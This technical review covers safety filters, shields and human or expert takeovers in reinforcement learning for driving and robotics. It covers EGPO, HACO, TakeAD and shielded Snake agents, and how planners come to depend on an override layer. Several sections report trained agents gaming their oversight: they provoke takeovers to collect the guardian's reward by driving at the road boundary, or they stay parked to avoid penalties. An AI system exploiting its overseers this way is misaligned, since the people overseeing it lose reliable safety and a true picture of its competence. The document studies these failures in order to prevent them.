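Many algorithms adjust the amount of noise as they train. In the illustration, less noise always means a higher score for a given positive λ, so training would reduce the noise and the margin would shrink. Engineers can also switch the noise off after training. A planner trained with σ = 0.1 and λ = 9 would then propose 0.87 every time. The layer would never correct it, but the planner would still keep the margin of 0.13 it learned while training with noise.

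The formula holds only for a penalty proportional to the correction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues and Markgraf and colleagues both square the size of the correction, so small corrections are penalized very little. In the illustration, a squared penalty with a weight of 9 gives an override rate of about 43% if σ is 0.1 and about 10% if σ is 1, so the override rate again depends on the noise. A fixed penalty per override makes any unsafe proposal worse than a safe one just below the limit, but proposals of 1.1 and 5 get the same penalty. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which proportional penalties often did better than fixed ones or none.

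They also tested the squared penalty, with weights from 0.1 to 2, on four simulated tasks outside driving. With an algorithm called A2C, whose policy is random like the one in the illustration, the penalty clearly improved results on two balancing tasks (a pendulum and a quadrotor) and slightly improved them on managing a building's energy use. It slightly worsened them on the fourth task, in which a point has to take the shortest path around obstacles. The best route in that task passes close to the unsafe region, so any caution lengthens the path. A driving planner that gets more reward for following closely is in a similar position. Larger weights also sometimes made results much worse on the pendulum, even though safety and performance agreed there.

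### Filters, penalties and resets on a quadrotor

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested three changes to training on a small quadrotor, the Crazyflie 2.0. The changes were filtering the actions during training, subtracting the filter's squared correction times a weight α from the reward, and starting each training run in a state that the filter can certify as safe. The filter is a projection layer with a 20-step lookahead.

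In simulation, the drone had five seconds to fly a figure of eight, earning up to one point per step for staying near the target path, or 250 points in all. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path itself. The drone therefore couldn't follow the whole path legally, and a policy that chased points would press against the limits. The researchers trained each version five times with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used on-policy algorithm, and tested it from 100 starting points. These are the average scores:

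| Training | Score with the filter | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 for breaking a limit | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| All three changes, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| All three changes, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| All three changes, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| All three changes, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The third row is what we would expect from aliasing. With a light penalty, the policy flew well with the filter on, but its own proposals were almost worthless. With α at 10 or more, the average score was the same with and without the filter. However, a heavy penalty lowered the score, which at α = 100 was about 12 points below the best, much as a high λ reduces acceleration in the illustration. The scores without the filter also varied a lot at α = 10, with a standard deviation of 50. Every policy still broke limits when it flew without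 the filter, though less often at the highest penalty.

The case for training with the filter is weaker if only the score with the filter on matters. The best filter-trained version beat the plain version by 7%, but beat a version trained with an ordinary penalty for breaking limits by only 2%. Flights with a real Crazyflie gave a similar result. The plain version scored 264 out of a possible 375 points, a version with a stronger penalty for breaking limits scored 312, and the best filter-trained version scored 316.

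In *Improving Safety Filter Integration for Enhanced Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig report results for every combination of the three changes. Filtering alone scored 206, correction penalties alone 210, safe starts alone 213 and all three together 214. The standard deviations were around 13 to 17 points, so this ranking isn't firm. In the penalty-only version, the simulator carried out the unsafe proposals and the filter only determined the penalty, so the policy experienced the real consequences of its proposals and aliasing could not arise.

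The effect on safety during training was much larger. The plain version broke a limit on 83% of training steps. Filtering cut this to 8%, and filtering with safe starts cut it to about 0.2%. Safe starts matter because a drone can begin inside the limits but be moving too fast for any action to keep it there. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers softened the limits so that the filter could always find an answer. Training with both changes also reached 80% of its final score ten times faster than plain training, although each step took several times as much computation.

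### When the layer replaces or masks

Aliasing works differently when the safety layer doesn't pick the nearest safe action. The survey by Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on two tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilizing a quadrotor. Replacement performed best on these tasks, even though it is comparatively simple to build. Adding a penalty for each safety intervention improved training further.

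One possible explanation is that a replacement can itself be a penalty. Suppose the layer in the illustration responds to any acceleration above 1 by braking at 4 m/s². All unsafe proposals still lead to the same result, but that result is now bad. With σ = 0.1 and no explicit penalty, the planner does best with an average proposal of about 0.76, and the layer overrides it on only 0.7% of steps. But a planner that starts at 5 gets the same braking whether it moves to 4.9 or 5.1, so it may never find the safe range.

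This explanation of the survey's result is uncertain. The substitute action may also have been a good one, since the safe action in a balancing task is often to move back towards balance. On a motorway, braking is safe but usually slows progress, so the ranking may not carry over to driving.

With masking, there are no corrections to penalize. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, applies masking to motorway lane changes. They used 5.1 hours of German traffic recordings from the highD dataset, split into scenarios of about 12 seconds. In each scenario, they removed one vehicle and gave the planner the task of driving from where that vehicle started to where it ended up.

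The planner could change lanes left or right, or stay in its lane. The layer predicted every position that the surrounding vehicles could physically and legally reach, and masked any manoeuvre that might conflict with them. If it could not verify any manoeuvre, a cruise controller with a proven safe distance took over. The reward gave 100 points for reaching the goal and smaller amounts for approaching it. It subtracted 100 for a collision, and further points for getting too close to another vehicle.

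With the mask in place, the planner caused no collisions in training and never broke the safe distance. The reward penalized both, but the layer removed every situation in which the planner could have incurred these penalties through its own driving and learned from them. The reward also did not penalize relying on the backup controller.

Krasowski and colleagues trained two kinds of network, a plain one and one with memory, each with and without the layer. They then tested all four in both conditions:

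| Trained | Tested | Reached the goal | Caused a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the layer | Without it | 95–97% | About 1% |
| Without the layer | With it | 87% | 0% |
| With the layer | With it | 75–88% | 0% |
| With the layer | Without it | 25–62% less often than in the first row | 23–27% |

The planners trained with the safety layer crashed in about a quarter of the scenarios when it was removed, far more often than the planners trained without it. Krasowski and colleagues attribute this to the planners never having encountered dangerous situations in training. Real drivers might have avoided some of these crashes, since the other vehicles followed recorded paths and couldn't react, but both groups of planners faced the same traffic.

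Surprisingly, training with the layer brought no advantage even when the layer stayed on after training. The network with memory did about as well either way, and the plain network did worse if it had trained with the layer. Networks trained with the layer learned in one million steps instead of three million, but training took more computing time because the layer had to check every possible manoeuvre. An average step took 5.46 seconds instead of 0.112, or about 49 times as long, so even with a third as many steps, training took about 16 times as long overall.

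## Penalties for takeovers by a human or expert guardian

A safety layer that brakes or limits acceleration usually reduces the planner's progress, but a guardian can increase it. A guardian is a human driver or an expert driving policy that monitors the planner during training and takes over when it does something dangerous. A takeover may last several seconds, and the car often makes good progress in that time. If the learning algorithm credits the planner with this progress, the planner can score higher by provoking takeovers than by driving on its own.

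### Why provoking takeovers can pay

In a hypothetical example, the car earns 1 point per step while the guardian drives and 0.6 while a half-trained planner drives. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward adds up to 100 times its per-step value, so the guardian's driving is worth 100 points and the planner's 60. If the algorithm stores the planner's proposals together with the rewards that follow, a proposal that makes the guardian take over and keep driving appears to be worth 100 points.

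Any sufficiently dangerous proposal makes the guardian take over, and steering towards the edge of the road works almost everywhere. The planner can learn to do this without modelling the guardian, because training makes proposals more likely whenever high returns follow them. This is a form of action aliasing, since all rejected proposals lead to the same driving, but here that driving is also better than the planner's own. The training record won't reveal the problem as long as the guardian keeps the car on the road and the return stays high.

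A penalty for each step of a takeover removes the planner's incentive to trigger one if the penalty exceeds the guardian's advantage, here 0.4 points per step. Once the planner earns 0.9 points per step by itself, a penalty above 0.1 is enough. The penalty therefore has to be highest early in training, when the planner also triggers the most takeovers by mistake.

### Expert Guided Policy Optimization

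Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, designed a training method, EGPO, to address this problem. Their planner controls the steering, accelerator and brake of a car in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates roads with traffic, cones and warning triangles. The reward is the distance covered towards the destination, plus 20 points for arriving. The guardian is another planner that the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning, with very large batches and extra penalties for dangerous actions. In tests, the guardian reached its destination in 86% of episodes.

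At each step, a switch checks the probability density that the guardian's policy assigns to the planner's proposed action. If the density is at least a threshold η, the car executes the proposal. Otherwise, the guardian chooses the action, and the algorithm records a takeover step by setting an indicator c to 1. A takeover continues until a proposal passes this test. If η is zero, the guardian never acts. Performance fell as η increased above 0.05, because the planner had less freedom to explore.

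Peng and colleagues bound how often the car enters unsafe states during training, assuming that in any state the guardian chooses an unsafe action with probability at most ε. With a discount factor of 0.99 and η = 0.05, their bound on the expected discounted number of failures is at least 2,100ε, so it guarantees less than one failure only if the guardian errs less than once in 2,100 steps. The proof also assumes that the planner's probability density never exceeds 1. In a continuous action space, a planner that chooses nearly the same action every time can violate this assumption, and that action might be one of the few unsafe ones that the switch lets through.

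The guardian's actions also serve as demonstrations. The planner learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm whose critic, Q(s, a), estimates returns. For takeover steps, Peng and colleagues add a term to the loss that the critic's training minimizes:

β · (average Q of the planner's actions − average Q of the guardian's actions)

Conservative Q-learning lowers the critic's value estimates for the actions the planner would take in states where the guardian took over, and raises them for the actions the guardian took. The technique comes from research on learning from fixed datasets, where critics tend to overrate actions that the data doesn't cover.

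Marking the planner's actions as worse might seem enough to discourage takeovers, but it wasn't. EGPO therefore also limits their frequency. The planner must maximize its return subject to

c₀ + γ c₁ + γ² c₂ + … ≤ C

on average, where C is 20. According to the paper, 200,000 steps correspond to about 11 hours of driving, so one step is about 0.2 seconds. Twenty takeover steps amount to some four seconds of help in an episode that can last five minutes.

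A Lagrange multiplier λ turns this limit into a penalty. Training maximizes the return minus λ times the amount by which takeovers exceed C, so each takeover step subtracts λ from the objective. A second critic estimates how many takeover steps will follow an action, which lets the algorithm penalize the action for takeovers it causes later.

The usual way to set λ is to raise it a little whenever takeovers exceed the limit and lower it when they don't. The price then reflects the accumulated excess of the past. It keeps rising while the planner is already improving and stays high for a while afterwards, so the takeover rate can swing back and forth. EGPO instead uses a PID controller, a standard device in control engineering that combines a proportional, an integral and a derivative term:

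λ = 5δ + 0.01 · (sum of all δ so far) + 0.1 · (change in δ)

Here δ is the average number of takeover steps per episode minus C. Suppose episodes average 60 takeover steps in the first iteration and 30 in the second, so δ falls from 40 to 10. The proportional term alone is 200 in the first iteration, while in the second the whole of λ is 50 + 0.5 − 3 = 47.5. λ falls almost as soon as takeovers do, whereas an accumulating multiplier would still be rising.

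Peng and colleagues trained each version five times on 100 road scenes and tested it on 50 new ones, without the guardian:

| Version | Return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 388 | 0.85 |
| Without the conservative term | 378 | 0.80 |
| Without any reward from the simulator | 380 | 0.79 |
| Without PID control of λ | 339 | 0.67 |
| With a rule-based switch | 339 | 0.57 |
| Without the limit on takeovers | 38 | 0.00 |

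The full method nearly matched its guardian, which had a return of 392. Without the limit, takeovers became extremely frequent in training, and the planner learned to drive straight at the road boundary. In tests without takeovers, it left the road every time. This version kept the conservative term, so demonstrations of better driving did not stop the planner from relying on the guardian.

The planner trained without a simulator reward learned only from takeovers, yet it reached its destination 79% of the time. The switch probably kept it from learning to avoid takeovers by staying parked. The switch rejects any proposal that the guardian would be unlikely to choose, and an expert driver rarely stays parked on an open road, so standing still would also have triggered a takeover.

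The planner trained with the takeover limit averaged 27.5 km/h, compared with 15 km/h for a planner that only imitated 250,000 steps of the expert's driving, so the limit didn't make it drive too cautiously. Training with weaker guardians, which succeeded in only 60% or 30% of tests, caused more collisions and produced worse planners. Peng and colleagues suspect that a poor guardian takes over erratically, which makes the takeovers harder to learn from.

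### Human-AI Copilot Optimization

A human guardian can't supply a probability density for every proposal and reacts late. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) adapted the approach to a human who sits at a steering wheel and presses a paddle to take over. The method, HACO, has no automatic switch and no reward from the simulator, so everything the planner learns about good driving comes from the human.

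The planner learns this through a proxy value, which replaces an estimated return. On takeover steps, training raises the proxy value of the human's action and lowers that of the planner's proposal. On all steps, training also moves the value of the executed action towards the discounted value of the next state, as in ordinary reinforcement learning but without the reward. High values therefore spread backwards from the human's actions to the states and actions that came before them. An entropy bonus rewards the planner for varying its actions, which encourages it to explore whatever the human permits.

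The proxy value gives the planner a strong incentive to provoke takeovers, because human actions can gain value only during a takeover. Li and colleagues explain that the proxy value describes the combined driving of the planner and the human, so a planner that drives off the road and relies on the human to rescue it can still score well.

To counter this, HACO learns an intervention value, the expected discounted sum of future takeover costs. The planner maximizes the proxy value plus the entropy bonus minus the intervention value. Unlike EGPO, HACO has no target for the number of takeovers and no multiplier that adapts to it, so the design of the cost itself matters more. For a proposal a and a human action h, it is

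cost = 1 − (a · h)/(|a| |h|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions when each is drawn as an arrow. The cost is 0 if the arrows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

For example, an action can be written as a pair of steering and acceleration values, each between −1 and 1. If the planner proposes (0.2, 0.8) and the human brakes with (0.2, −0.8), the cosine is −0.88 and the penalty, one minus the cosine, is 1.88. If the planner proposes (0, −0.4) and the human brakes twice as hard, the penalty is 0. The cosine measures only direction, so a planner that brakes far too gently receives no penalty at that step. A penalty based on the size of the correction would count the difference.

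HACO applies this penalty only at the first step of a takeover. Li and colleagues reason that the planner's proposal at that step is the one that violated the human's intentions. Once the human is driving, the car no longer executes the planner's proposals, so there is less reason to penalize them. A half-second takeover therefore incurs the same penalty as a ten-second one.

The full method trained for about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, and the human drove for about 8,300 of those steps. The share of steps with the human in control fell as training went on. The car had about 30 collisions, while SAC with a collision penalty had roughly 2,800 and needed a million steps to reach a similar success rate.

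Li and colleagues repeated the main experiment three times but, because human time was scarce, ran each ablation only once:

| Version | Runs | Return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3 | 349 | 0.83 |
| Human takes over less often, for longer | 1 | 220 | 0.40 |
| No takeover cost | 1 | 85 | 0.00 |
| Constant cost of 1 per takeover | 1 | 23 | 0.00 |

Without a takeover penalty, the car drove directly towards the boundary, as it did in EGPO. This result comes from one run with one human, which is weak evidence, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the same failure occurred in all of EGPO's runs.

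The result with less frequent, longer takeovers is consistent with the first-step rule, which penalizes the planner only when a takeover begins. The planner is rarely penalized in that run, and each penalty covers more of the human's driving. The human also corrected fewer separate mistakes, which could have hurt the planner regardless of the penalty.

With a constant penalty of 1, the planner failed in another way. The car never moved from its starting point in the tests.

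### The timing error

Li and colleagues attribute the stationary car to a delay between a mistake and the human's response. Suppose the planner accelerates towards a row of cones and then starts to brake. The human needs half a second to react, so they take over when the planner is already braking. A constant penalty of 1 then applies to the braking, which was correct, but not directly to the acceleration that caused the takeover.

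In principle, the intervention value can attribute part of the penalty to the earlier acceleration, because it includes future penalties. But it also associates braking with a penalty. If this happens often, penalties fall on good and bad actions alike, and the planner can't learn to drive without incurring them, so its only reliable way to avoid takeovers is not to drive.

The cosine cost reduces the problem but does not remove the delay. In the example, the planner and the human are both braking when the takeover begins, so the cost at that step is close to zero and penalizes neither the mistake nor the recovery. The planner still learns what the human prefers from the proxy value.

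The ablation does not separate the effect of which actions are penalized from that of the penalty's size. A constant cost gives a penalty of 1 for every takeover, while the cosine cost gives only a small penalty when the planner and guardian roughly agree. The planner may have stopped driving because the constant cost penalized the wrong actions, because the total penalty was larger, or both. A run with a constant cost of 0.2 would have helped distinguish these explanations.

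Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *HAIM-DRL*, repeated the comparison in the same simulator with a different method. They kept HACO's proxy value and its cosine cost at the first takeover step, and added a cost for disturbing the traffic behind, based on how the following cars' speeds are predicted to change if the planner's action continues for a short time. The full version succeeded in 85% of tests. With a constant takeover cost, success fell to 2%, and the car again stayed at its starting point. Without any takeover cost, success was also 2%, and the car tended to drive straight towards the boundary.

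Huang and colleagues also ran these ablations only once, and their results are almost the same as HACO's, with returns of 219, 25 and 82 compared with 220, 23 and 85, and an identical success rate of 0.397 for the version with less frequent takeovers. Separate single runs with human guardians would normally differ by more than that, so it's hard to treat the two sets as independent evidence.

HACO's planners were cautious even with a well-designed takeover cost. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the planners tend to drive more slowly and yield more often at junctions than those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. They attribute this to the demonstrations. A human who rescues a car from a risky situation usually slows it down, so the demonstrations mostly show braking. Adjusting the takeover cost would not correct this. The planner would also need examples of the human speeding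 up or continuing when that was the right response.

Huang and colleagues plotted one episode for each method. The HACO car stopped completely three times, while theirs stopped once, to yield at a roundabout. Their disturbance cost may have encouraged smoother driving, but one episode per method is too little evidence to tell.

### Takeover data in end-to-end and vision-language-action models

Since 2025, researchers have also used takeovers to improve large driving models after their basic training. Some are end-to-end models, which drive directly from sensor data. Others, called vision-language-action models, also produce text, such as a short statement of what the car should do and why. The four works below use takeovers to find situations that the model handles badly and to show it a better response, rather than giving it a fixed penalty for each takeover.

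*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver with perfect knowledge of the simulated world, as the guardian. PDM-Lite takes over for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs from the model's by more than a set threshold. The model first learns to imitate the guardian's actions from these takeovers, mixed with its original training data. Preference optimization then compares the guardian's action with the model's most probable action in the same state and makes the guardian's action more likely. The loss falls to zero once the two actions are the same.

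Preference optimization penalizes the proposal implicitly, much as the conservative term does in EGPO. In an ablation on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 simulated routes, imitation alone raised the success rate from 25% to 30%, preference optimization alone raised it to 33%, and both together raised it to 35%. After four rounds of collecting takeovers and retraining, the success rate reached 41%. Liu and colleagues argue that imitation makes good actions more likely but doesn't suppress bad ones.

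Liu and colleagues' car still tended to stay put after stopping, so they added a rule that applies the throttle for one second if the car has stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle in front. This rule cut the share of routes that ran out of time from 29% to 14% before any training on takeovers, so a takeover penalty can't have caused the passivity. They attribute it to imitation learning and to a base model that detects traffic lights but doesn't recognize their colour.

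*CoReVLA* (2025) applies preference optimization to a vision-language-action model, using takeovers by human drivers in a simulator. This model also learns by comparing behaviours rather than from a penalty for each takeover.

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to make such a model respond before a takeover becomes necessary. PDM-Lite takes over if the model goes half a second without slowing down as it should behind another car, if a collision is less than a second away, or if the car is stuck because it keeps missing chances to change lanes. There is no expert action to copy for the second before each takeover, so the researchers supply text instead, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. The model's driving depends on the text it generates, so better warnings should lead to earlier braking.

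The model then practises in short reconstructions of the takeover scenes. For each scene, it generates eight candidate responses, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The reward subtracts the distance from the expert's trajectory at each step, and 30 points for a collision. It has no term for takeovers, and no guardian takes over inside the reconstruction, so the model can't increase its reward by provoking a takeover.

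After three rounds, the driving score, which combines route completion with traffic violations, rose from 84.8 to 89.7, and the average time to collision increased by about 12%. In an ablation of the first round, training on takeovers alone raised the average time to collision from 7.23 to 7.56 seconds. With improved text labels, it was 7.53 seconds, and adding the text for the one second before each takeover raised it to 7.99 seconds. This suggests that models can learn from the moments before a takeover to keep larger margins.

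Gao and colleagues also tested the models without the rule that nudges a stationary car forward. In this test, 12% of routes timed out with the original model and 9% with theirs. Taking over from a stuck car probably helped, because it gave the model examples of when to set off.

These three works collected their takeovers in simulation. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead used 11,162 takeovers by drivers and safety testers on public roads in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Such takeovers also appear in disengagement counts from road tests, but they are flawed as training data because some come too late and others are unnecessary. A model that imitates the recording of a late takeover also learns to wait too long.

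To address the timing, Ren and colleagues assemble alternatives to the recorded trajectory for each moment in the six seconds before a takeover. Some are the human's correction moved between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds earlier. Others are the model's plans and random variations on them, included in case the takeover was unnecessary or an earlier correction would leave the road. A separate network, trained on expert driving and the takeover logs, scores every candidate. Its training lowers the score of a recorded trajectory that ended in a takeover, relative to the average alternative. This is the method's closest equivalent to a takeover penalty, and it covers the six seconds before the takeover instead of a single step.

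The best candidate trajectory replaces the recorded one as a training target only if it scores clearly higher, which happened for about a third of the targets in this period. The driving model then trains on the revised targets. It never interacts with the scoring network on the road, so it can't raise its score by provoking a driver.

In tests on simulated reconstructions of other real takeovers, the success rate rose from 70.9% for the original model to 81.6%. Imitating the recorded takeovers directly raised it only to 75.3% and slightly worsened the handling of cars cutting in. Moving the corrections earlier by up to 2.5 seconds gave a success rate of 81.5%, compared with 75.9% for shifts of up to 1.5 seconds. This suggests that many of the recorded corrections came too late to be good examples.

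Ren and colleagues also trained the driving model directly to increase the score. This reached 77.3%, less than the method with revised targets. They suspect the model moved towards trajectories unlike those the scoring network had learned to judge. Optimizing a score derived from takeovers can therefore cause problems even when there is no guardian to exploit.

However, the success rate is not a good test for passivity. The checks Ren and colleagues list are for collisions and invalid trajectories, so a model that had become more hesitant could still pass. Surrounding traffic also followed its recorded path, so it wouldn't have reacted to a car holding it up.

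### How large the charge should be

When a guardian drives during reinforcement learning, engineers still need to choose a takeover penalty that is neither too small nor too large. In the opening illustration, suppose the half-trained planner triggers takeovers on 30% of steps even when it drives as well as it can. Before penalties, it earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72 points per step, while a planner that provokes constant takeovers earns 1. A planner that stays parked earns nothing, but it also incurs no penalty if the guardian leaves it alone.

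| Charge per takeover step | Provokes constant takeovers | Tries to drive | Stays parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 3 | −2.00 | −0.18 | 0 |

Driving is the best of the three only if the penalty is between 0.4 and 2.4. The upper limit depends on how often takeovers occur. It is 1.4 for a planner with takeovers on 60% of steps and 6.4 for one with takeovers on 10%. A penalty that suits a competent planner can therefore train a less competent one to stay parked, which gives it no practice at driving.

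Badly timed penalties make this worse. With a penalty of 3, a planner that reduced its takeovers to 10% of steps would earn 0.34 points per step, so driving would be worthwhile again. To reach that rate, it has to learn which actions cause takeovers. If the penalties fall on its recoveries instead of its mistakes, it may never improve enough.

EGPO's adaptive multiplier λ sets the takeover penalty automatically, but this works only if the planner can reduce its takeovers. Peng and colleagues note that with η = 1, the guardian does all the driving, and λ grows large and damages training. The limit C and the threshold η therefore need to be compatible.

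If the guardian also takes over from a parked car, parking earns the same as provoking constant takeovers, and driving is the best option at any penalty above 0.4. EGPO's switch and the rule for stuck cars used by Gao and colleagues have roughly this effect. However, a planner could still creep along just fast enough to avoid a takeover. HACO's human guardian could also step in when the planner did something trivial instead of driving, yet the planner with the constant penalty still ended up parked. Bad timing may be enough to make a planner passive even when the guardian doesn't accept a parked car.

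## What happens when the override layer is removed

In the EGPO and HACO ablations, planners trained without a takeover cost drove straight off the road when tested without a guardian. The same test works for planners trained with any override layer. A planner that drives safely can look the same as one that the layer corrects in time. Turning the layer off makes the vehicle execute whatever the planner proposes, so the results show what the planner has learned.

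### Training and testing with and without the layer

Almost any planner does worse without its layer, so switching the layer off for a single planner says little about dependence. A better design trains two planners, one with the layer and one without, and tests each both ways:

| | Tested without the layer | Tested with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained without the layer** | What a planner learns from its own mistakes | How much the layer helps such a planner |
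| **Trained with the layer** | What a planner learns behind the layer | How the two perform together, as in training |

The left column, which shows how each planner drives without the layer, measures dependence. If the planner trained with the layer does worse there than the planner trained without it, training with the layer has left it less able to drive alone. The drop from right to left in the bottom row is a less reliable measure of dependence, because it includes the protection that the layer gives any planner. Subtracting the drop in the top row corrects for this. Both planners must also stop learning before the test, or they may learn during it what they missed in training.

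Some studies compare driving with and without a filter, but only for policies trained without one. In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), an undertrained driving policy caused on average 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions in four traffic scenarios without a filter, and none with one. The filter clearly works, but these results don't measure how training with it would change the policy.

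### Shielded agents in a game of Snake

The clearest four-cell results outside driving come from *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), which used a two-player version of Snake played in a network of corridors. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off its opponent. At each crossing, a shield computes the risk of a collision within the next 15 steps for each corridor and blocks those with a risk above 1%, but always leaves the safest one open.

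One agent had a reward that encouraged recklessness: 100 points for a win and only 10 for an apple, with 100 points off for a loss and 50 for a tie. To win by cutting off the other snake, it had to get close. Könighofer and colleagues trained it with no shield, with a plain shield, and with "informed" shields that also subtract 100 points for each blocked action. After 270,000 training steps, each version played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one:

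| Training | Reward without shield | Wins without shield | Reward with shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 78 | 870 | 96 | 913 |
| Plain shield | 39 | 698 | 93 | 906 |
| Informed shield, blocks above 1% risk | 60 | 776 | 98 | 919 |
| Informed shield, blocks above 50% risk | 45 | 741 | 97 | 925 |

The four agents perform almost equally with the shield on, but when the shield is off, the agent that trained without it is the best by a wide margin. Removing the shield lowers that agent's score by 18 points and the score of the agent trained with the plain shield by 54, so about 36 points of the larger drop come from training with the shield. During training, every shielded agent earned more reward than the unshielded one, so anyone choosing by training curve would have rejected the agent that performs best without the shield.

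Könighofer and colleagues explain the plain shield's result by noting that an agent that is never penalized for an unsafe action may rate it as a good alternative to a safe one. For the informed shields, they suggest that the penalty comes too early. The agent is penalized for an action that could lead to a collision some steps later, not for the one that directly causes it, which makes it harder to learn what to avoid. The size of the penalty is probably not the problem, since a blocked action carries the same penalty as losing a game.

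A more cautious agent, rewarded mainly for eating apples, showed a similar pattern. Training with the strict informed shield greatly reduced its collisions in unshielded tests, but the agent trained without a shield still had fewer.

### Two causes of dependence

A planner can fail without its override layer because it learned to propose dangerous actions without being penalized. It can also fail because the layer kept it out of dangerous states, so it never learned to recover from them. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, describe both causes and try to remove them. In their task, which is again not driving, small simulated robots cross an arena with round obstacles, and a central barrier-function filter corrects their accelerations during training.

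To deal with unpenalized mistakes, they replaced SAC, whose critic can overrate unsafe proposals, with implicit Q-learning (IQL). IQL learns only from the actions the robots executed, so it never has to estimate the value of a proposal that the filter changed. To deal with missing states, they added distillation. They generated artificial situations in which robots are close to an obstacle or one another and moving closer, so no robot had to enter these situations, even in simulation. They then computed the filter's response and trained the policy to imitate it.

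The table gives the share of test episodes with a collision after they removed the filter. All policies trained with three robots.

| Training method | 3 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 100% |
| SAC with distillation | 0% | 13% |
| IQL with distillation | 0% | 7% |

Changing only the learning algorithm removed most collisions in the familiar setting, which suggests that unpenalized mistakes were the main cause there. It didn't help in a crowd of 16, where near-collisions are much more common than in the training data. However, the two remedies overlap, because distillation also teaches the policy not to propose unsafe actions, and with three robots it was enough even for SAC. The 98.3% therefore can't be divided between the causes.

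The Snake results fit this account too. A 100-point penalty discourages unsafe proposals, and with the strict shield it recovered about half of the reward lost with the plain shield. But the agent still never experienced what happens after an unsafe move, so it never practiced recovering from one.

A driving planner needs practice recovering from danger even if it never proposes an unsafe action, because another driver can cut in. Engineers can test separately for the two causes of failure after the override layer is removed. Frequent overrides in ordinary traffic suggest that training did not penalize the planner for unsafe proposals that the layer corrected. If the planner rarely needs correcting but crashes when a test without the layer starts it close to another car, a lack of recovery practice is the more likely cause.

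Penalizing corrections during training can be enough for a single robot to work without the filter. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot with a filter and a reward term that discourages unsafe proposals, and it then climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without the filter. When Gadipudi and colleagues applied this approach to acceleration-controlled robots in their own task, a single robot collided in at most 4% of episodes, but teams of three collided in 23–67%. Because this was a rival team's version of the method, the results may understate how well it can work.

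### Fading the layer out

Engineers can make the layer unreliable during training instead of removing it all at once. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested this on six grid-world tasks, which again did not involve driving. The agent has to, for example, reach a goal, catch a robot or collect rocks with only partial information about its position or surroundings. The shield tracks every state the agent might be in and permits only actions that are safe in all of them.

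Carr and colleagues trained agents behind the shield for 1,000 episodes. They then either switched it off or applied it with a probability p that fell gradually from 1 to 0. Whenever the shield was inactive, an unsafe action had its real consequences and the agent received the negative reward. These are the numbers of episodes with a safety violation, averaged over the six tasks, for training runs of 5,000 episodes:

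| Training | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

Carr and colleagues describe the agents as overly reliant on the shield after a sudden switch-off. Assuming the first 1,000 episodes had no violations, almost half of the remaining 4,000 had them. Gradual switch-off had few violations during learning partly because the shield still protected the agents while p was falling. The count after learning is better evidence, and in that period gradual switch-off had about a hundredth as many violations as sudden switch-off.

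Even a slightly unreliable layer can be enough to discourage unsafe proposals. Suppose an unsafe proposal scores 1 point if the layer corrects it and loses 100 if it doesn't. If the layer corrects it with probability p, the average score is p − 100(1 − p), which is negative when p is below about 0.99. The layer therefore needs to miss only about one unsafe proposal in a hundred for such proposals to lose points on average. Fading the layer gives the agent experience it would otherwise lack, since it sometimes reaches states the layer would have prevented. Fading also causes real violations during training, so for a car this method should be used in a simulator.

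Even agents that abruptly lost their shield ended with half as many violations as agents that never had one, which seems to contradict the Snake results. One reason is that Carr's agents kept learning for thousands of episodes after the shield was switched off, while the Snake agents had finished training. Carr's unshielded agents also performed poorly, rarely reaching a goal. In one maze, an agent choosing actions at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield but reached the exit after about 47 with it.

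### Ending the episode at each intervention

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, designed a method, SAILR, whose policy should be safe once the intervention mechanism is gone. It starts from a backup policy μ, such as braking to a stop. A function Q(s, a) estimates the risk of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes action a now and the backup policy acts from then on. The backup policy intervenes when

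Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η

where η is a small threshold. The rule asks how much riskier the proposal is than the backup, not how risky it is in itself. Suppose η is 0.05. If accelerating carries a risk of 0.08 and braking 0.01, the backup policy intervenes. If a car is already sliding on ice, with a risk of 0.62 for steering and 0.60 for braking, it leaves the planner in control. A fixed limit of 0.05 on the risk itself would override every action there, although the backup is hardly any better.

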